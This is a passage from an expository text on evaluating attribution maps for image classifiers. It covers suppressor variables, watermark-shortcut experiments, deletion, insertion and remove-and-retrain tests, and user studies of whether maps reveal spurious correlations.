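| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
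| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The corner pixel, x₂, takes the same two values whichever label is correct, so it can't predict the label by itself. The stroke pixel, x₁, is 0 half the time, which leaves the label ambiguous. But x₁ − x₂ recovers the label every time. The best score therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁, and a saliency map marks both pixels equally.

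If the noise in the two features is only partly shared, the best weights are in the proportion

1 : −c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the noise's standard deviations. With equal noise and a correlation of 0.5, the suppressor gets half the weight of the informative feature, with the opposite sign. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many other methods too, and most of them also gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

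Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By that standard, the map is wrong about x₂. But it describes the network correctly, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the score by 1.

The Pattern method, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models, gives x₂ no credit. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the table is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But it has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a pixel that the model never uses. If we add a third pixel that always equals x₁ and give it a weight of 0, its covariance with the output is also 1.

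*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) extended the example to small artificial images. Most methods, including relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP, could not separate the informative pixels from the suppressors. The paper also gives a medical example in which the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might then wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

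Suppressors also complicate the repairs for shortcuts. Someone who sees the corner pixel highlighted might mark it as irrelevant and retrain with a penalty on its gradient, even though nothing was wrong with the model. In the example above, the retrained model could use only x₁ and would have to guess in half the cases, so its accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 per cent.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

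In February 2026, *Feature salience* reported an experiment that compares a shortcut, a possible suppressor and an unfamiliar object directly. It used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text near the top. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the pictures:

- The watermark was on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was informative.
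- It was on half of each, so it said nothing about the class.
- It was on none.

For each version they trained 25 networks, using five random divisions of the data and five random starts for each division. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more doglike than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the average for each of the nine combinations of training and test pictures.

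| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% dogs, 20% cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The performance of the networks in the top row fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The networks in the middle row did about equally well everywhere.

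The researchers then took 1,440 test pictures, made a copy of each with and without the watermark, and computed maps with five methods: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, and relevance propagation with the epsilon rule and with the alpha-beta rule. Gradient SHAP is a form of expected gradients, here with a single baseline of zeros. They took the absolute value of every score and calculated

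(average score of a pixel in the watermark) / (average score of a pixel in the whole image)

A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average. For cat pictures with the watermark, the ratios were as follows.

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
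| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures had ratios between 0.99 and 1.24. Dog pictures and watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

The watermark was bright in every case, and brightest for networks that had never seen one. The first column of numbers would stand out if the maps mainly showed what was informative, and the second would be well above the third if they mainly showed suppressors, but neither is the case.

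The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. With all the networks pooled, the presence of the watermark explained between 45 per cent (deconvolution) and 67 per cent (the epsilon rule). When they compared only the networks for which the watermark had been either informative or uninformative, this difference explained 2 or 3 per cent. An edge filter and the raw picture, neither of which involves a network, also gave higher ratios when the watermark was present. *Feature salience* concludes that the maps mostly reflect whatever is conspicuous in the test image and depend little on what the network learned.

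### Reversed colours

The watermark was both bright and full of sharp edges, so the researchers tested which of these mattered. They repeated the experiment with reversed colour coding, with 1 as the darkest value and 0 as the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost exactly as before.

The maps changed a great deal. With Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the ratio regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the ratio for two of the three kinds of network and had no visible effect on the third. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still marked the watermark more strongly than the rest of the image. The researchers infer that the first three methods respond mainly to raw pixel values and the last two to edges and similar structure.

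For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, much of this is probably the effect that Kindermans and colleagues described. With a baseline of zeros, both methods weight each pixel by its value. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9, an ordinary pixel has 0.5, and both have the same average gradient. When zero means black, the watermark pixel scores 1.8 times as much as the ordinary one. Reversing the code makes zero mean white, so the baseline becomes a white image. The pixels' values are then 0.1 and 0.5, and the watermark pixel scores a fifth as much as the ordinary one. The epsilon rule also weights each pixel by its value, but so does the alpha-beta rule, which kept marking the watermark, so this weighting can't be the whole explanation.

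A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, supports the same conclusion. The researchers coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. For one set of networks, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. These networks scored 96.8 on similar test pictures but only 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of the map that fell on lightness rose with the brightness of the test picture, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a shortcut. Only deconvolution behaved as one would want. Its maps gave more weight to lightness in darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

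### Influence on the output without learning

The conclusion in *Feature salience* goes somewhat further than the evidence. The most striking case is the networks trained without watermarks, which can't have learned anything about them. But the watermark still affected their output. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7 when it was mostly on dogs. The larger drop suggests that the watermark pushed the score towards "cat" on average, because that does the most harm when most of the marked pictures are dogs. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what influenced such a network's decision, even though the network hadn't learned to look for it.

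The figure of 2 or 3 per cent comes from comparing only the two kinds of network that had seen watermarks in training. When all three kinds were included, training explained between 8 per cent (the epsilon rule) and 31 per cent (deconvolution) of the variation. The maps depended on training mainly because unfamiliar watermarks scored higher than familiar ones. The researchers acknowledge that novelty and informativeness may both play a part.

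The result for the networks for which the watermark was uninformative is harder to explain away. The watermark had little effect on their accuracy, which was 88.6 with watermarks and 89.2 without, yet it still scored about 1.7 times the average with most of the methods. One possible reason is that the ratio uses absolute values. Suppose the watermark has two pixels. In a network that learned the shortcut, they might contribute 2 and 2 to the score for "dog", for a total of 4. In a network that learned to cancel the watermark out, they might contribute 2 and −2, for a total of 0. The absolute values add up to 4 in both networks. The researchers discarded the signs because they wanted a measure of importance that didn't favour either class. But in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the signs were the part of an Integrated Gradients map that changed most clearly with the weights, so signed maps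 might have distinguished the networks better.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They used one simple type of network and each method's default settings. They also didn't control the informative parts of the animals, which may have scored as high as the watermark or higher.

Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who looks for shortcuts by eye. They would see a bright watermark on the map and might well suspect a shortcut, but only one of the three kinds of network had that fault. In the horse case, the researchers confirmed their suspicion by pasting the tag into another picture. A similar test here could add the watermark to each test picture and record how much the score for "dog" changes, and in which direction. If the signed scores on the watermark matched that change in all three kinds of network, the maps would be right about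 the watermark's influence, and the mistake would be to infer from that influence that the network had learned a shortcut.

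## How can one measure whether a map is right?

Pasting a watermark into a picture tests one suspicion about one area. To test a whole map, researchers usually remove pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what influences the network's output, the score should fall quickly. The pixel flipping that Bach and colleagues applied to digits is a test of this kind.

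A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, therefore ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance and replaced them with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7 per cent of the image. They used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated every replacement ten times so that the result would not depend on a single random choice of colours.

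### Areas under and over the curve

Suppose we cut an 8 into four patches and the score starts at 1.0. When we remove the patches in the map's order, it falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. We plot the score against the share of the image removed and join the points with straight lines. This gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, and the average height of a strip is halfway between its two ends. The area under the curve is

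0.25 × (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.31

If we remove the patches in a random order and get scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the area is 0.64. The map's order gives a smaller area because it removes the important patches sooner.

This area is the deletion score, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularized along with the insertion score. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches, most relevant first, so a good map gives a large area.

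Two maps can have the same insertion score but different deletion scores, because insertion mainly rewards finding enough evidence, while deletion rewards finding all of it. Suppose either of the first two patches is enough for the classifier to give a score of 1, and the other two patches don't matter. One map ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2. Both get an insertion score of 0.875, because adding patch 1 brings the classifier's score to 1. But their deletion scores are 0.375 and 0.875, because the second map ranks patch 2 last, so the classifier's score stays at 1 until that patch is removed.

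Samek and colleagues instead measured the area over the curve, which is the average fall in the score f over L removals:

(1/(L + 1)) × Σ_k [f(original image) − f(image after k removals)]

In the first example, the good map scores 0.64 on this measure and the random order scores 0.38, and here a higher score is better. The random order also scored 0.64, but on the other measure.

Some papers also remove the least relevant pixels first. The score should then stay high, so a larger area under the curve is better. Trędowicz and colleagues report this version in one table and ordinary deletion, where a smaller area is better, in another. If the filling is the same, removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, so it is not independent evidence.

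In the tests by Samek and colleagues, relevance propagation had the largest area over the curve on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. Some of the researchers had developed relevance propagation, but the test uses only the order of the scores, not their sum. The plain gradient gave less stable results. With the same network, it did worse than a random order on one collection of scenes, SUN397, but started out clearly better than random on another, MIT Places. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were unreliable on SUN397 because its pictures differed from the network's training images.

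They also measured how small a file each map compressed to, reasoning that a good map contains little noise. Relevance propagation did best here too. But a small file shows only that a map is tidy. A map with one bright pixel in a corner would compress very well whichever pixels the network had used.

### Removing pixels and training again

A network's score can fall because an altered image is unlike its training images, even if the missing pixels did not matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to rule this out with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the new networks do badly, the removed pixels must have held information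 that the rest of the image lacked.

They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels from the images in ImageNet and in collections of bird and food photographs. Across all the methods and variants, this produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

Retraining made a large difference, as Carter and colleagues also found later. Removing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent.

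Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each example had 16 numbers, and only four of them carried information about the label:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

The label is positive when a number z is positive, and z affects only the first four of the 16 numbers in each input. The other 12 contain only noise. The researchers removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with those 12. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

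The 12 numbers share the noise η with the informative four, so they are suppressors, and the original model may depend on them. But a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative numbers alone. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the label that cannot be recovered from other pixels, and the original network may not have used those pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose maps they are testing, and that removing duplicated information may not affect the result until every copy is gone.

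On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and they did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help, and it made the results worse for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which computes their variance.

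Squaring the scores without averaging also raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Part of this gain may come from strongly negative pixels, which rank last by their original scores but move towards the top after squaring. These pixels are evidence against a class, and they can hold as much information about the label as pixels that support it.

### When the hole has the shape of the digit

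ROAR has another weakness, which is easy to see with digits. Suppose a map of a 3 marks every inked pixel and we replace those pixels with grey. The image now shows a grey 3. A new network can learn to read it, so accuracy stays high and the map appears to have missed the important pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels the map had selected. With masks from Integrated Gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

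They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the image after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the leak, what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask adds for someone who already has the filled image. If a single colour fills every hole, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the leak counts in full.

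Rong and colleagues therefore made the holes harder to recognise. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the formula. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a single colour, and many more when they were filled this way.

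They compared eight attribution methods and computed the rank correlation between the orders in which different tests placed them.

| Tests compared | Single colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
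| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the order of removal could completely change which methods looked good. Filling them from neighbouring pixels made the tests agree much better, though at a correlation of about 0.6, many methods could still rank differently from one test to another. It also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

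The new filling also changed SmoothGrad's ranking. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad now came first in both orders of removal, ahead of the plain version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found the last two far better than the others. However, when Rong and colleagues used ROAR itself on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant pixels first, plain Integrated Gradients ranked best. The filling therefore does not fully explain the disagreement between the two studies, and the different images and networks probably also contributed.

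Filling from the neighbours does not remove every bias. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. If a map selects every other pixel of a thick stroke, a network can still read the stroke from the pixels in between, whereas a blurry map selects the whole stroke, so all of it is removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the methods that did badly removed scattered pixels.

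### Two blocks, one digit

Tests with planted ground truth avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter builds the images and knows which pixels the network must have used. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built one such dataset, BlockMNIST, from MNIST. Each image has two stacked blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

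The researchers trained ordinary networks and robust ones. A robust network learns to classify training images correctly after a program has changed each one slightly in whatever way most misleads the network. Both kinds reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions.

A good map should therefore highlight only the digit. The gradients of robust networks did so, but those of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. This happened with both a fully connected network and the convolutional ResNet-18. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, and called this feature leakage.

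In a smaller example of the effect, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The score can be computed by adding up the first five. If the third number is 1, the score is 1, and all of it comes from the third number. But the gradient is 1 for all five, because increasing any of them would raise the score by the same amount. Gradient times input would pick out only the third number.

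A network with a hidden layer could in principle learn a rule whose gradient singles out the number that holds the evidence. Shah and colleagues trained an ordinary one with 10,000 hidden units. It classified every example correctly, but its gradient was equal for all five numbers. They also proved that a network of unlimited width can separate the classes as widely as possible and still have an equal gradient for every number. After robust training, the gradient stood out only at the number that held the evidence.

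The gradients of ordinary networks may still be right. A gradient measures sensitivity, and a stroke drawn in the null block could well change the score, since digits appear there in half of the images. The check on the null block also concerned predictions, which can stay the same while the scores shift. But someone who takes the gradient to show the evidence in this particular image would be misled.

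The researchers used DiffROAR, a form of ROAR, to test whether the same thing happens on other images. It trains one network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. If the networks reach 70 and 60 per cent, the result is 10 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average.

| Images | Gradient of ordinary networks | Gradient of robust networks |
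|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Above zero | Well above zero |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | About as good as random | Above zero |
| CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet | Below zero when keeping less than 40% of pixels | Mostly above zero |

The negative results mean that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for predicting the class than those with the largest. DiffROAR fills the removed pixels with a single value, so the shape of the mask can leak information here too. The BlockMNIST result doesn't have this weakness, and it also favours robust networks.

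BlockMNIST requires specially built images. Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed modifying an existing collection instead, by reassigning the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them and then adding a feature that does. Suppose we label each digit A or B by tossing a coin and then put a small mark on every A. On new images treated the same way, a network that ignores the mark will be right about half the time, so one that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using it. The correct map still isn't always obvious, because the evidence for B is the absence of a mark, and a method that can't assign importance to blank pixels will miss it.

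SMERF, a benchmark of synthetic images that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, also lets the experimenter control how complicated the network's rule is. Existing attribution methods showed serious weaknesses on it. A method that finds a single mark may still fail when the meaning of one feature depends on another.

### How the protocol changes the verdict

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examines how much the details of a removal test matter for a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The classifier is a transformer, so the researchers could remove a patch by leaving it out of the attention computation, without filling it with anything. A convolutional network doesn't offer this option.

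One study compared leaving patches out with filling them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values were far outside the range of any real scan in the test set. The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, and lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients for the class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the image.

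| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.008 and HiResCAM did slightly worse than it. When the researchers left the patches out instead, the two methods beat it by 0.176 and 0.095. Black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their location hardly mattered. The random ranking's score also rose from 0.355 to 0.512, so a deletion score means little without a random ranking tested in the same way.

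Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. The filling does strongly affect the gaps between methods and how they compare with random, but it affects the top places less. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two in all four columns. Their order changed, but the differences between them were smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

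Whether a map depends on the class made a bigger difference. Grad-CAM computes a separate map for each class, while some attention maps are the same for every class. To compare them more fairly, the researchers averaged the maps of class-specific methods over all three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients. With patches left out, Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. The last layer's attention, which doesn't depend on the class, scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from computing its map for a specific class.

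According to the paper, the result can also depend on patch size and on whether one records the probability of the predicted class or of the correct class, but the experiments did not vary either. The experiments covered one classifier, which was right on only 57 per cent of 116 test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but these effects may differ in size for a better one.

### What an applied paper now reports

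Papers that apply these methods increasingly include such tests. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small convolutional network that recognised diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52 per cent accuracy. Because the photographs had a uniform background, they wanted to make sure the network used the leaves. They showed maps from Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, checked that randomising the weights destroyed the Grad-CAM maps, and measured insertion and deletion on 200 test images.

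| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.932 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.925 | 0.340 |
| Random | 0.902 | 0.225 |

The maps were better than random on insertion but clearly worse than random on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture, so the network can still recognise a disease after losing one compact region. They treat insertion as the more informative test.

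Their explanation is plausible, but they give it after seeing the results. Insertion hardly separates the rankings here, because even a random order scored 0.902, which left little room for improvement. The random order may also be a poor control for deletion. If it removes isolated pixels all over the leaf, it disturbs the texture everywhere, while Grad-CAM removes one smooth area. A better control would be the map of a different leaf, which would have a similar shape but highlight the wrong place. These numbers only weakly support the claim that the highlighted areas drove the decision.

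### Which comparisons survive a change of metric?

The ranking of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared changed with what replaced the removed pixels, which images were used and the order in which pixels were removed. A paper that shows one of them ahead on a single test therefore gives little reason to prefer that method.

Trędowicz and colleagues found that a method's rank can change considerably with the test. They compared ten methods on one transformer. In the first test, they removed the least relevant pixels first and filled the gaps with a single colour. Integrated Gradients came eighth, and LeGrad, a method for transformers, came fourth. In the second, they kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest as in ROAD. Integrated Gradients then came fourth and LeGrad eighth. Their own method, SEAMS, came first in both tests and on a second transformer.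 However, increasing its number of optimisation steps from 50 to 500 improved its result in the first test from 64.9 to 68.3 and worsened its result in the second from 79.6 to 73.1. Longer runs produce smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels.

The criticism that the plain gradient is a poor guide to the informative pixels holds up better. For ordinary networks, the gradient often did no better than random when Samek and colleagues replaced squares and when Hooker and colleagues retrained, and in BlockMNIST it marked both the right block and the wrong one. These tests have different weaknesses, so a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain all the results. There are exceptions, such as the house numbers. The plain gradient also does well in tests that randomise a network's weights, but a map can depend closely on the weights and still be a poor guide to where the evidence is.

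The advantage of robust networks also appeared with retraining and with planted ground truth, but the same team ran both experiments and tested only the plain gradient. On the breast scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did best with every filling, as long as they could use the class. On the leaves, however, Grad-CAM did worse than a random order on the deletion test, so its success with one network and one kind of image may not carry over to another.

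## Do the maps help people find faults they were not looking for?

Deletion scores and planted ground truth test a map without anyone looking at it, but a person using a map to find a fault has to look at it, notice something odd and decide that it is a fault. The researchers who found the copyright tag on the horse photographs did this without expecting a tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether other people could count on doing the same. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has not been told that it relies on a hospital tag.

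### Networks with known faults

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays showing five stages of growth, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each flawed network, they linked one class to an artificial signal: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that the network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as flawed if the signal moved more than 85 per cent of these images to the linked class, and as sound if the share stayed below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

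The study compared attribution maps, a concept method called TCAV, and influence functions. The attribution maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. TCAV needs example images that share a feature, such as a tag. It finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates these images from others, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the network's error on a given test image.

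The researchers compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map marks only the signal. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
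| Flawed network on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and sound networks on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

On tagged images, the flawed network's maps marked the tag fairly well, so someone who already suspected that the network relied on the tag could confirm it. The maps mostly missed the blur. Like the colour of a digit, blur changes how existing pixels look without adding a separate object for a map to mark.

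Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may inspect only images without one, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no warning. Their numbers alone don't establish this. By their own definition, a method fails when its maps for the flawed and sound networks are highly similar, and on these X-rays only guided backpropagation's maps were. The other methods' maps differed, but maps from two sound networks trained from different random starts might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

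The practical argument is stronger. The engineer has only one network, so she can't compare its maps with those of a sound one. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. The network classified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that image could not show the cause. A method that traced the decision back to the training images highlighted the patch in the most influential one. The copyright tag was easier to find because many of the horse photographs had it.

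The other explanations in the 2022 study also depended on what the user chose to test. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign of a fault. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the test image had a tag. They also ranked more images of the correct class near the top, which could make a flawed network look better than a sound one.

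### False alarms

The last row of the table shows that maps from networks that did not rely on the tag still resembled the ideal map for a network that did. On dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps were slightly more similar to that ideal map than the flawed network's were (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw such a map could easily reject a sound network.

Structural similarity probably exaggerates the problem. It equals 1 wherever both maps are blank, so if two maps are blank over the same 60 per cent of an image, that area alone adds 0.6 to the average, whatever the maps show at the tag. But this affects flawed and sound networks alike, so it doesn't explain why their scores were so close. The watermark experiment on cats and dogs, which used a different measure, also found bright watermarks in the maps of networks that had never learned to use them. TCAV raised fewer false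 alarms.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions. The table shows the median answers.

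| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective for someone who doesn't know about the signal.

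This seems slightly too harsh on the maps. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the flawed classifier than for the sound one, with or without a warning. The control group showed no such drop. But the flawed classifier's median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps made people hesitate without leading them to reject it. The study is also weaker evidence about professionals than the word "practitioners" suggests. According to the appendix of Adebayo and colleagues, 51 of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

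### Why the task matters

User studies of attribution maps seem to contradict each other partly because they set different tasks. Suppose a classifier labels every snowy picture "wolf", and of every ten such pictures, nine show wolves and one shows a husky. Anyone who notices that the maps highlight snow can predict the classifier's next answer. But the maps highlight snow in all ten pictures, so they don't help anyone judge whether a particular answer is right. To report a fault, people must also know that snow isn't a proper reason to call an animal a wolf. Most people know this, but few know whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a proper reason for a diagnosis.

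Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One control group saw only these. Another also saw a map of the most conspicuous object, made by a program that did not use the classifier. Other participants saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

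| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown attribution maps did not do significantly better than people shown a map made without any information from the classifier. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those shown no map. Both results come from a deliberately difficult set in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, many because the researchers had altered the images to fool the classifier. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any of the groups judging dogs.

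The maps seemed more useful on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted easy and hard images by how often they occur, people shown only the classifier's confidence scored 84.8 per cent and people shown maps scored up to 88.8. On ordinary dog photographs, people with or without maps did worse than an automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. Of 11 experts who judged ImageNet pictures, the five shown Grad-CAM maps scored 68.0 per cent and the six shown similar training images scored 76.7, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

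### Doctors with heatmaps

Recent studies with doctors mostly test whether explanations improve diagnosis. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with a classifier's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when they also had explanations. They had the predictions in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. The gain was modest and uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary attribution maps.

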